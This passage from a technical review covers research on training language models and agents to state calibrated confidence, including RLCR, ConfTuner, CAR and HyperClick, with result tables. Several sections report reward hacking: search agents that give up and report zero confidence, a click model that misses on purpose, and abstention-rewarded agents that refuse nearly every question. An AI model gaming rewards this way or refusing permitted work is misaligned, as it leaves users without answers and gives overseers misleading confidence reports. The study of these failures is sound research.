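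Within the training domain, RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Its advantage over the classifier is less clear. On mathematics, the two had the same ECE and the classifier ranked answers much better, so a developer who only needs scores for familiar problems might prefer the classifier, though it requires running a second model. RLCR ranked answers better outside the training domain in both cases.

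Averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens takes much less compute than RLCR. On HotpotQA, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69, though the margins of error overlap. Its ECE was 0.36. A correction fitted on labelled questions could have removed most of that error, but none of the baselines includes one. On mathematics, the baseline's AUROC was 0.52, close to chance.

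Most of the improvement comes from the reward, not the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was still only 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar datasets, removing the analysis raised RLCR's ECE from 0.21 to 0.26. The analysis also lengthens the output, from 113 to 249 tokens on HotpotQA and from 179 to 300 on the unfamiliar datasets.

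RLCR improves calibration more for some models than for others. On HotpotQA, it cut ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B. Both models had an AUROC of 0.58 afterwards, so they learned to estimate their overall accuracy better than they learned to tell right answers from wrong ones.

In one variant, the model was first trained on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. This raised its AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, matching the classifier, but its accuracy outside mathematics fell to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this restored accuracy to 49.8%.

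RLCR scores one answer at a time, so a model can give 0.8 confidence to each of two contradictory answers in separate attempts. On unfamiliar datasets, the confidences for rival answers added up to more than 1. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the reward to several answers written together, each with its own confidence. If only one answer can be right, the confidences must sum to at most 1. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses could be valid, this raised the average number of correct diagnoses in a set of three from 0.65 to 0.77, but lowered the accuracy of the top diagnosis from 55% to 43%.

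### Scoring every possible number at once

The exact optimum of the RLCR reward is hard to reach because training reveals only whether each answer was right, not p, the model's chance of being right. Suppose p is 0.6. Stating 0.6 earns 0.84 after a right answer and −0.36 after a wrong one, but on average it earns only 0.01 more than stating 0.7. Training has to detect that small difference despite the much larger variation in reward between right and wrong answers.

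Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, reduce this problem by training only the confidence. The model answers a question, and the method then reads off its probability wᵢ of writing each number i from 0 to 100 as its confidence. The loss, called the tokenized Brier score, is the average squared error over all these numbers:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ (z − i/100)²

This loss compares all 101 numbers the model could write against the same outcome, whereas reinforcement learning scores only the number it wrote. If an answer has probability p of being right, stating a probability c gives an expected squared error of (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The loss is therefore lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to p, which is 67 if p is 0.667. The loss doesn't reward correctness, but it applies only to the choice of number, so it doesn't directly reward worse answers either.

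ConfTuner needs little data. It trained on one answer to each of 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which took four minutes on four GPUs, whereas RLCR generated 32 responses to each of 20,000 questions. The table shows three open models before and after training, first on HotpotQA and then averaged over HotpotQA and four other datasets.

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
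| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.11 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.44 → 0.19 | 0.52 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.62 → 0.69 |

Qwen remained far from the optimum even after training on HotpotQA with a loss that provably favours stating the true chance of being right. Its ECE on that dataset was still 0.42. It answered 28.6% of the questions correctly, so stating 29% every time would have given an ECE near zero. Its AUROC was 0.72, so it ranked its answers reasonably well, and the error was mainly in the overall level of its stated chances.

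The coarseness of the confidence scale matters less. Qwen and Ministral used a scale from 0 to 9, on which the nearest value is never more than 0.056 from the true chance. Rounding to that value adds at most 0.003 to the expected squared error. Li and colleagues trained Llama on both this ten-value scale and a 101-value scale, and its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.06 with ten values and 0.04 with 101.

Training a model's stated confidence can still affect its answers, because the same weights produce both. Accuracy fell in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, usually by a few points at most. The largest drop was 5.7 points, for Ministral on StrategyQA.

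Much of the benefit is available without changing the model. A linear classifier applied to the unmodified Llama's last hidden state, and initialized from the model's output weights, had an average AUROC of 0.66 and an ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.67 and 0.11 for ConfTuner. The Llama trained with ConfTuner could also rate answers by GPT-4o, whose weights outsiders can't change. Its ratings had an average ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own ratings. Most of that gain came from HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, and the difference was small on the other three datasets.

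### A second number for the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, and RLCR rewards it for being confident anyway. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, therefore ask the model for two numbers, its confidence a in the answer and its confidence r in the reasoning. The reward is

- 1 − (1 − a)² − 0.4(a − r)² if the answer is right
- −a² − 0.15r² if the answer is wrong

After a right answer, the model loses reward if the two numbers differ. After a wrong answer, it also loses reward for having expressed confidence in its reasoning.

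This reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. When an answer has an even chance of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of about 0.47 in the answer and 0.34 in the reasoning. The answer confidence is biased by at most about three percentage points, but the reasoning confidence isn't a probability that the reasoning is sound. Nobody labels the reasoning during training, so the model learns to set both numbers only from whether the answer was right.

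Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics and ran RLCR themselves for comparison. Here "elsewhere" means six datasets of factual questions and general reasoning.

| Model | Reward | Accuracy on mathematics | Accuracy elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Right or wrong | 56.9% | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 54.8% | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.16 |
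| Qwen3-8B | Right or wrong | 66.6% | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| | RLCR | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | Right or wrong | 59.5% | 40.5% | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| | RLCR | 52.1% | 42.1% | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 43.3% | 0.64 | 0.19 |

RLCR lowered the distilled Llama's accuracy on mathematics by more than seven points, although in theory the calibration term doesn't reduce accuracy. The weaker incentive on hard questions could be one reason, but the paper doesn't test this. The smaller differences in that column mean little, because the mathematics average gives equal weight to six tests, two of which have only 30 problems. The 1.7-point difference between RLCR and RL-ARC on Qwen2.5-7B is equivalent to about three of those problems.

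RL-ARC's ECE is consistently lower across the models, but the improvement seems to come mostly from the overall level of confidence. When the researchers randomly shuffled Qwen2.5-7B's confidences among its answers, ECE outside mathematics rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, still slightly below RLCR's unshuffled 0.20. The AUROC of 0.54 is consistent with this explanation, since the model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar questions.

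It is also unclear why the method works. When the researchers kept only the 0.15r² penalty, ECE outside mathematics was 0.15, the best in that comparison. Without the term that links the two numbers, this penalty shouldn't change which answer confidence earns the most reward, because the model can avoid the penalty by always writing 0 for its reasoning. Perhaps a model that has learned to write one low number tends to write another, or perhaps the difference is partly due to random variation between training runs. Across the six weight settings the paper reports, ECE ranged from 0.16 to 0.20.

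### Questions unlike the training data

A proper scoring rule favours stating the true chance of being right only on questions that the reward has scored. It doesn't guarantee accurate estimates on a new subject, where the model's success rate may be very different. The results for Qwen2.5-7B after RLCR training on HotpotQA vary widely between unfamiliar datasets. The last column gives the Brier score that would result from stating the model's accuracy on each dataset as the confidence for every answer. MATH-500 contains competition problems, and CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

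| Dataset | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The model clearly beat the constant only on TriviaQA. It was mostly overconfident on SimpleQA, where it was rarely right, and mostly underconfident on CommonsenseQA, where it was nearly always right. Its confidences apparently stayed too close to its middling success rate in training. But its AUROC was above 0.7 on four of the six datasets, so its ability to rank answers carried over better than its overall level of confidence. As with HTC, labelling some questions from the new subject could correct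 that level.

ConfTuner's calibration also depends on its training data. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on GSM8K's school mathematics instead of HotpotQA, its ECE on GSM8K improved from 0.13 to 0.08, but its ECE on HotpotQA worsened from 0.04 to 0.23.

Separate classifiers can be even less predictable on new datasets. Damani and colleagues trained two on the same HotpotQA answers, one with a logarithmic loss and one with the squared error. The first had an ECE of 0.64 on SimpleQA and 0.07 on GSM8K, while the second had 0.06 and 0.63. A good result on one new dataset can also be luck. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had an ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, better than RLCR's 0.30, because it gave near-certain confidence estimates everywhere and happened to be right 91% of the time on that dataset.

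## What changes when the model acts through tools?

An agent that searches or runs code bases its answer partly on what the tool returns, so its confidence should reflect the quality of that material as well as its own knowledge. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools make a model more or less confident when it is wrong. They compared Qwen2.5-3B when it answered from memory, when it was prompted to use a tool, and when it was trained by reinforcement learning to use one. The search tasks came from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. In the code tasks, the model could run Python on problems from MATH-500 and two years of AIME, a mathematics competition.

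The researchers measured confidence only on questions that the model got wrong in all three set-ups (memory, prompted tool use and trained tool use). The table gives the results in that order.

| Dataset | Tool | Accuracy | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5% → 34.3% → 43.1% | 0.88 → 0.90 → 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% → 22.4% → 27.4% | 0.86 → 0.91 → 0.97 |
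| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2% → 4.4% → 18.2% | 0.97 → 0.92 → 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7% → 5.8% → 19.8% | 0.97 → 0.90 → 0.88 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4% → 48.6% → 77.0% | 0.97 → 0.91 → 0.89 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while code made it less confident. The differences between memory and trained tool use were statistically significant. Xuan and colleagues attribute them to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and a passage that shares words with the question can be mistaken for support. The agent may also become more confident because it has searched.

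This explanation is plausible but untested. The study did not test both tools on the same questions, so the difference could come from the subject matter rather than the tool. It also covers only one small model. Running code is also only as good a check as the code itself. The programming agents in *Multi-step SWE* often stopped after passing tests that repeated their misreading of the task.

Higher confidence in wrong answers doesn't necessarily mean worse calibration, because search also made more answers right. If the model was about as confident in all its answers from memory as it was in the wrong ones, its confidence on Natural Questions exceeded its accuracy by about 0.72, compared with an ECE of 0.53 for the trained search agent. When the model was prompted to use code on MATH-500, its confidence in wrong answers fell by 0.06, but its accuracy fell by 15 points, so overconfidence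 probably grew.

### Keeping right answers ahead of wrong ones

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents to state a confidence with each final answer, a method they call Calibration Agentic RL (CAR). The agents learned with GRPO on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia on a local server. One version of the reward puts a weight λ on the squared error from RLCR:

R = z − λ(q − z)²

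As before, z is the outcome (1 or 0) and q is the stated confidence. With λ = 1 this is RLCR, under which a right answer with q = 0 earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with q = 0. An agent that has learned to state zero confidence on hard questions therefore gains nothing by getting them right unless it also raises its confidence.

The margin-separated calibration reward (MSCR) removes this overlap:

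- 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²] if the answer is right
- −β₂q² if the answer is wrong

The positive constants β₁ and β₂ set how much the model's stated confidence affects the reward. A correct answer earns at least 1 and an incorrect one at most 0, so a correct answer always earns more, whatever confidence the model states.

MSCR is closer to the plain Brier reward than it looks. With λ = 1/3, the weighted version also separates the two cases, since a right answer earns at least 2/3. If β₁ and β₂ are both 0.5, MSCR is exactly 1.5 times that reward, and GRPO largely cancels such a factor when it divides by the group's standard deviation. If the two constants differ, MSCR is no longer a proper scoring rule. The confidence that earns the most is then

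q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p))

where p is the true chance of being right. With β₂ twice as large as β₁, the best confidence for an answer with an even chance is 1/3.

The table compares the rewards on Natural Questions (NQ) and on SimpleQA-verified, a checked subset of SimpleQA that the agents didn't train on. "Correctness only" is ordinary search training, which gives no reward for confidence.

| Model | Reward | NQ accuracy | NQ ECE | NQ AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
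|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.53 | 0.60 | 34.8% | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| | Brier, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.09 | 0.94 | 21.2% | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| | Brier, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.31 | 0.68 | 35.8% | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| | MSCR | 45.5% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 36.6% | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 61.1% | 0.36 | 0.56 | 40.7% | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| | Brier, λ = 1 | 65.2% | 0.22 | 0.69 | 24.4% | 0.05 | 0.94 |
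| | Brier, λ = 1/3 | 67.7% | 0.28 | 0.63 | 40.5% | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| | MSCR | 69.3% | 0.24 | 0.64 | 40.9% | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | Correctness only | 45.7% | 0.45 | 0.63 | 42.2% | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| | Brier, λ = 1 | 28.5% | 0.12 | 0.92 | 33.1% | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| | Brier, λ = 1/3 | 44.2% | 0.27 | 0.72 | 40.1% | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| | MSCR | 45.5% | 0.27 | 0.72 | 41.8% | 0.11 | 0.93 |

The best calibration in the table comes from agents that have stopped trying to answer many questions correctly. The scores of the 3B agent with λ = 1 match, to three decimals, those of an agent that reports only 0 or 1 as its confidence. Such an agent would report 0 on about 69% of Natural Questions and get all of those wrong, and report 1 on the rest and get 71% of them right. Xuan and colleagues call this behavior reward hacking. It is consistent with the weak spot at zero confidence, and it is much worse than the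 accuracy loss of about one point that Damani and colleagues saw when they trained a model with RLCR on HotpotQA without tools.

Compared with ordinary training, MSCR lowered ECE and raised AUROC on these two datasets, and its accuracy was at most half a point lower. Its ECE was slightly lower than with λ = 1/3 in every case. Both rewards separate right from wrong, so the separation can't explain that difference, but the choice of constants or random variation between training runs could.

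The agents are still far from calibrated on the data they trained on. For all three models, always stating the agent's average accuracy would give a better Brier score than MSCR on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA (0.25 against 0.30 for the 3B agent on Natural Questions). On SimpleQA-verified, the MSCR agents score clearly better than that constant would (0.11 against 0.24 for Qwen3-4B). The agents without confidence training also ranked their answers better there, so failed searches may just be easier to recognize on that dataset.

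To test transfer, Xuan and colleagues connected the agents to a commercial web search service without retraining them. Accuracy on SimpleQA-verified roughly doubled, to between 70% and 85%, and stayed within a point of the ordinary agents'. They report that the MSCR agents remained better calibrated. AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.82 for the 3B model but fell from 0.83 to 0.77 for Qwen3-4B, so confidence didn't become better at separating right answers from wrong ones in every model. Better search also reduces calibration error substantially by raising accuracy, even if the agent's confidence doesn't change. An agent that is certain of every answer has an ECE of 0.65 when 35% of its answers are right and 0.24 when 76% are.

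For mathematics, the researchers trained a new 3B agent with the same reward and a Python interpreter. Because the agent was new, the experiment shows that the reward works in another field, but not that a search agent's calibration carries over. ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500, but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on AIME 2024 and from 0.69 to 0.52 on AIME 2025. Even with a tool that was supposed to ground its confidence, the agent remained badly overconfident on the AIME problems, which it could rarely solve.

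### Training the choice of tool

CAR trains a number attached to an answer, but many of an agent's decisions don't produce an answer. In the web shop, the agent may have to choose between looking up the order and asking which order the customer means. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, train a choice between four actions: answer directly, call a tool, ask for missing information, or admit that the request can't be met. Their method, TRUST, measures the agent's uncertainty by perplexity. For a response z of n tokens in situation s,

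PPL(z) = exp(−(1/n) × Σⱼ log p(zⱼ | s))

Perplexity is 1 if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and about 1.11 if it gave every token 0.9. Within each GRPO group, TRUST compares the wrong decisions with the right ones:

m = average PPL of wrong decisions − average PPL of right decisions

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/0.1))

R = R_format + R_answer + c × R_action

R_action is 3 for the right action, 2 for a near miss and 1 for a clearly wrong action. In a near miss, the agent confuses answering with calling a tool, or asking with declining. Suppose wrong decisions have an average perplexity of 1.3 and right ones 1.1. Then m = 0.2 and c = 0.88, so the reward is 1.76 higher for the right action than for a clearly wrong one. Swapping the two perplexities lowers c to 0.12 and the difference in reward to 0.24.

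The signal is the probability that the model assigned to its own text, rather than a confidence that the agent writes down. This probability is available for every decision without extra output, but a user has to choose a cut-off.

How the reward improves that signal is less clear than Zhou and colleagues suggest. The value of c directly changes how much the choice of action counts relative to the answer and the format. Zhou and colleagues describe c as pushing wrong decisions towards higher uncertainty, but all the responses in a group share the same c, so no response earns more for being unsure when it is wrong. The formula also makes c smallest when the wrong decisions are the confident ones, which weakens the action reward where the agent most needs correcting.

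The method still helped in practice. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Thinking before training, after GRPO with c fixed at 1, and after TRUST. When2Call tests the four-way choice, and ToolSandbox is a set of conversational tool-use tasks. The overlap compares the perplexities of right and wrong decisions, so a lower value means the two are easier to tell apart.

| Measure | Before training | GRPO, c = 1 | TRUST |
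|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of perplexities | 34.5% | 70.2% | 35.3% |
| When2Call accuracy | 69.4% | 72.5% | 80.8% |
| Unsupported tool calls | 41.5% | 5.7% | 17.8% |
| Direct answers where a tool was needed | 17.1% | 24.8% | 5.1% |
| BFCL-V4 score | 38.6 | 39.0 | 48.0 |
| ToolSandbox score | 52.9 | 39.4 | 56.4 |

Ordinary GRPO training made the agent confident in its right and wrong decisions alike. TRUST avoided this, but its confidence didn't separate right decisions from wrong ones any better than the untrained model's had. It also reduced one kind of error, but unsupported tool calls were three times as common as after ordinary GRPO. Setting c to 1 removes the uncertainty signal but also gives the action reward more weight, because c is otherwise always below 1. A run with c fixed at a lower value would show which of these changes matters.

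On BFCL-V4, the score on one group of simpler calls rose from 38.0 to 89.2, while the score on multi-turn tasks fell from 52.0 to 49.6, so the overall gain doesn't come from longer interactions.

Zhou and colleagues also applied the method to whole runs. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, read each training run and labelled up to two turns where the choice of action mattered most. Training then added the TRUST reward at those turns to a reward for completing the task. Qwen3-8B trained with both rewards scored 68.3 on ToolSandbox and reached 62.3% accuracy on When2Call, compared with 61.2 and 43.8% when trained with the task reward alone. The labels may be unreliable, since an instruction-tuned Qwen3-235B scored only 42.3% on When2Call, although reading the complete run makes labelling easier. The measurements of overlap cover only single decisions, so it is unknown whether perplexity separates good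 turns from bad ones within a run.

### Paying an agent to decline

Another approach is to reward abstention directly. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal r, answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds r. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *To Answer or to Abstain*, using search agents built on Qwen2.5-7B. With r = 0.05, an agent trained from scratch should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 5%, but it refused 99.9% of the time. The researchers attribute this to how much easier it is to refuse than to search over several steps.

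The normalization in GRPO probably makes matters worse. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports a similar failure with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining on a question that has an answer, and −λ for a wrong one. Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 9% for λ = 0.1. Yet agents trained with standard GRPO abstained on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Suppose four of eight attempts are wrong and four abstain. Their rewards are −0.1 and 0, but GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which turns them into −1 and +1. The result is the same for any positive λ, so a small penalty pushes the model towards abstaining as strongly as a large one. *EchoSpec* keeps the effect of the penalty small by subtracting the mean without dividing.

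Zhang, Fan and colleagues instead vary the refusal reward with the difficulty of the question. For each question, they first estimate p, the rate at which an agent that never abstains answers correctly, with a minimum of 0.05. The refusal reward is 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing once p is above about 25%, compared with 50% for γ = 1. The method also lowers the refusal reward when the agent refuses more often than expected, and raises it when the agent refuses too rarely.

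The best results came from agents that had first learned to search by imitating a stronger model. The figures are averages over three sets of questions that require several searches.

| Refusal reward | Right answers | Refusals | Precision when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Varying, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

The varying reward cut wrong answers from about 44% of all questions to 28% and lowered right answers by only 2.3 points. A fixed reward of 0.2 led to almost the same share of wrong answers but lowered right answers by 6.4 points. For agents trained from scratch, the varying reward prevented the collapse, though it lowered right answers from 49.3% to 45.9%.

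These rewards teach an agent whether to decline but do little to teach it when. A refusal after one search gets the same reward as a refusal after ten. *EchoSpec* adds a bonus for retrieving relevant evidence, which at least encourages the agent to search before it gives up. Lin and colleagues cite *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) as an example of training that rewards timely abstention over a run. But the "trajectories" in *TIAR* are eight separate answers to one question, and its method favours abstention more strongly when most of the attempted answers are wrong. The method also beat a fixed abstention reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, in a single training run.

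Two other methods come closer to training the timing. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) covers conversations in which the user supplies the problem piece by piece, and rewards the model for holding back when it can't yet solve the problem. Without that reward, the model tended to attempt an answer at every turn. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) makes abstention an action that the model can take at any token. Abstaining ends the output and earns a fixed reward, so the model does better to stop once the expected reward from continuing falls below that amount.

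In that last setting, stopping late mostly wastes computation, whereas an agent that stops late may already have done lasting harm. *AgentAbstain* (2026) notes that the reason to abstain may appear only after the agent has used its tools, and that recognizing it after an irreversible action doesn't undo the action. In the shop example, an agent that deletes the old address and then declines to continue would earn the same refusal reward as one that declined before touching the account.

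### Copying a teacher's certainty

Developers often build a cheaper agent by distillation, training a student model to imitate a teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each token. The teacher can be the same model with extra information, such as a worked solution. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a teacher that has seen the solution has good reason to be certain. The student copies this certainty without having the same information.

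The tests used science questions and ToolAlpaca, a set of tool-use tasks. After distillation, Qwen3-8B's average confidence on the tool tasks was 0.996, but it got 67.6% of them right. Average confidence rose in all eight comparisons with the undistilled models. Accuracy rose more each time, so the gap between the two narrowed, slightly in some comparisons and substantially in others. These mixed results only partly support the paper's conclusion that distillation makes overconfidence worse.

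The proposed remedy, CaOPD, keeps the teacher's reasoning but replaces its stated confidence. The student attempts each question several times (eight is usually enough) and learns to state its success rate on that question as its confidence. The table compares CaOPD on the tool tasks with SDPO, which is the same distillation without the confidence replacement, and with three kinds of reinforcement learning.

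| Training | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B ECE | Olmo-3-7B accuracy | Olmo-3-7B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 65.7% | 0.30 | 68.4% | 0.29 |
| RLCR | 61.9% | 0.18 | 60.6% | 0.21 |
| CAR | 60.2% | 0.18 | 58.4% | 0.23 |
| SDPO | 66.2% | 0.30 | 68.0% | 0.31 |
| SDPO with CaOPD | 70.9% | 0.13 | 67.6% | 0.18 |

Accuracy was 5.5 and 10 points lower with CAR than with ordinary GRPO in this comparison, whereas Xuan and colleagues found almost no loss with MSCR. The tasks and models differ, and proponents of a rival method ran this comparison, so it doesn't show whether CAR usually lowers accuracy. It suggests, though, that developers should measure accuracy again after adding a confidence reward.

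CaOPD gives every attempt at a question the same confidence target, so the student learns how hard the question is for it but isn't directly trained to tell whether a particular attempt worked. On the tool tasks, a right answer from Qwen3-8B received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one only 57% of the time.

Calibration also got worse when the subject changed. A model distilled on tool tasks had an ECE of 0.60 on chemistry questions without CaOPD, and still 0.36 with it. After further training on science questions, the ECE was 0.13 with CaOPD and 0.51 with distillation alone.

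These results don't directly show whether a large agent's calibration carries over to a smaller one, because teacher and student were the same model. There is reason to doubt that it does. A forecast fitted to the teacher's runs will be too optimistic in situations that the teacher could handle and the student can't, and the student's mistakes take it into situations that the teacher seldom met. Lin and colleagues found no study that measured the calibration of whole-run forecasts on a student agent's own runs, so a developer would have to collect such runs and check.

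### Steps without a confidence of their own

CAR trains the agent to state its confidence with the final answer, after it has finished searching. This may be soon enough when the agent is answering a question, since the user can still ignore the answer. But an agent handling an order may have changed the address several steps earlier, and the reward doesn't teach it to state low confidence at the step where the problem began.

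The reward can even push those earlier steps in the wrong direction. GRPO gives every token in a run the same credit, including those in its tool calls. Suppose four runs fail, three with a stated confidence of 0.9 and one with 0.1. With β₂ = 1, MSCR gives −0.81 to the first three and −0.01 to the last. Training then makes everything in the fourth run more likely, including its searches, even if they were no better than those in the other runs. This should average out over many groups if search quality and stated confidence are unrelated, but it adds noise to an already weak signal.

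A direct remedy would be to restart the agent repeatedly from an intermediate state and train its confidence at that step to match its success rate. Lin and colleagues note that some reward models for mathematical reasoning already learn from such restarts, and *The Illusion of Certainty* suggests extending CaOPD to single steps as future work. A mathematics problem is easy to restart from any line, but restarting an agent requires restoring the whole environment, including the pages, files and database that its earlier actions changed.

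## How is confidence trained for clicks on a screen?

A single click is much easier to label than a step in the middle of a run. If a dataset gives the box around the right element on a screenshot, a program can check whether a click landed inside it without restarting an agent. Researchers at Xiaomi used such boxes to train HyperClick, which they first posted in October 2025. The model reads a screenshot and an instruction, then writes the coordinates of a point and a confidence to three decimal places.

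### A target that peaks at the centre

HyperClick learns with GRPO. The reward for each attempt adds three parts:

R = R_format + R_correct + [1 − (q − t)²]

R_format rewards output in the required form. R_correct is 1 if the click lands in the box and 0 if it misses. In the last part, q is the stated confidence and t is its target. RLCR would set t to 1 for every right click. HyperClick instead lets the target fall away from the centre of the box (x₀, y₀) along a bell curve:

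t = exp(−½ [((x − x₀)/σₓ)² + ((y − y₀)/σᵧ)²]) inside the box, and t = 0 outside it

In the paper's preferred setting, σₓ is a quarter of the box's width and σᵧ a quarter of its height. The target is then 1 at the centre, 0.61 halfway to the middle of an edge, 0.14 at the middle of an edge and 0.02 in a corner.

The developers took their training data from about 50,000 examples from phones, websites and desktop programs, most of them in public datasets. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the examples and gave it eight more attempts, with some randomness, at each one it got wrong. They used the examples it then got right for reinforcement learning. They used an equal number that it had got right the first time for a warm-up, which also taught the model the output format.

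This selection provides GRPO with groups of clicks in which some hit and others miss. It also makes the mix of easy and hard examples artificial. The results for RLCR suggest that a model's overall confidence tends to stay near its success rate in training, so HyperClick's confidence may be too low on screens where it succeeds much more often than in training, and too high where it succeeds much less often.

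### Why the model learned to miss

When the developers rewarded confidence alone, accuracy fell to 2.1%. The model had learned to click in the wrong place and state a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues saw the same kind of collapse when they trained a model to answer questions and rewarded only the Brier term.

An identity in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* helps explain it. Applied to HyperClick's target, the expected confidence reward is

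1 − Var(t) − (q − E[t])²

An honest confidence removes the last term but not the variance, which depends on where the model clicks. Suppose two buttons look equally likely to be the right one. A click at the centre of either has a target of 1 or 0 with equal chance, so the variance is 0.25 and the best expected reward is 0.75. A click on an empty part of the screen is certain to have a target of 0, so it earns the full reward of 1 if the model states a confidence of 0. The model can easily exploit this because most of a screen lies outside the right element.

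Adding the correctness reward removes the incentive to miss deliberately. The guess between the two buttons now earns 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 on average, while the deliberate miss still earns 1. A click that hits the centre with chance p and otherwise misses earns 1 + p² on average, which exceeds 1 whenever p is above zero. Clicks away from the centre are never worse than a deliberate miss, because their targets vary less.

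The collapse may not happen in every training run. An earlier version of the paper reported that the model reached 48.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro with a confidence reward and no correctness reward, compared with 48.2% with the full reward. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 instructions for professional software on high-resolution screens. The simplest explanation for the conflict between this result and the collapse is that the exploit was available in both runs, but the model learned to use it in only one.

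### Does the confidence reward improve the clicks?

On ScreenSpot-V2, which has 1,272 instructions and larger targets, HyperClick-7B reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 92.3% without the confidence reward. The difference is about 18 clicks, or about 1.4 standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent samples, so it could be due to chance.

The earlier version's results on ScreenSpot-Pro suggest a smaller effect. Accuracy was 47.7% without the confidence reward and 48.2% with it, a difference of eight clicks. Rewarding only the format gave 47.5%, while the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 26.8%. A format reward carries no information about where to click, so most of the improvement over the untrained model probably came from the warm-up. The safest conclusion is that HyperClick states a confidence without losing accuracy.

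### What does a confidence of 0.14 mean?

A model maximizes HyperClick's confidence reward by stating the expected target E[t], which is the chance of a hit multiplied by the average target among hits. The reward-maximizing confidence is 0.14 for a click that is certain to land at the middle of an edge, and also for a click that has a 14% chance of landing on the right element but would land at its exact centre if it did. The two clicks should therefore get the same confidence, even though the first will work and the second will probably fail.

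A model that doesn't know exactly where the box ends is more likely to miss near an edge, so lower confidence there makes some sense. An accurate estimate of the chance of a hit would already account for this. HyperClick's target lowers confidence further, even for clicks that are certain to hit.

The developers say that the target is not an absolute probability, but ECE treats confidence as the chance that a click lands in the box. Their main calibration result is an ECE of 0.249 on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 0.481 to 0.631 for three baselines. *SafeGround* also counts a click as right whenever it lands in the box.

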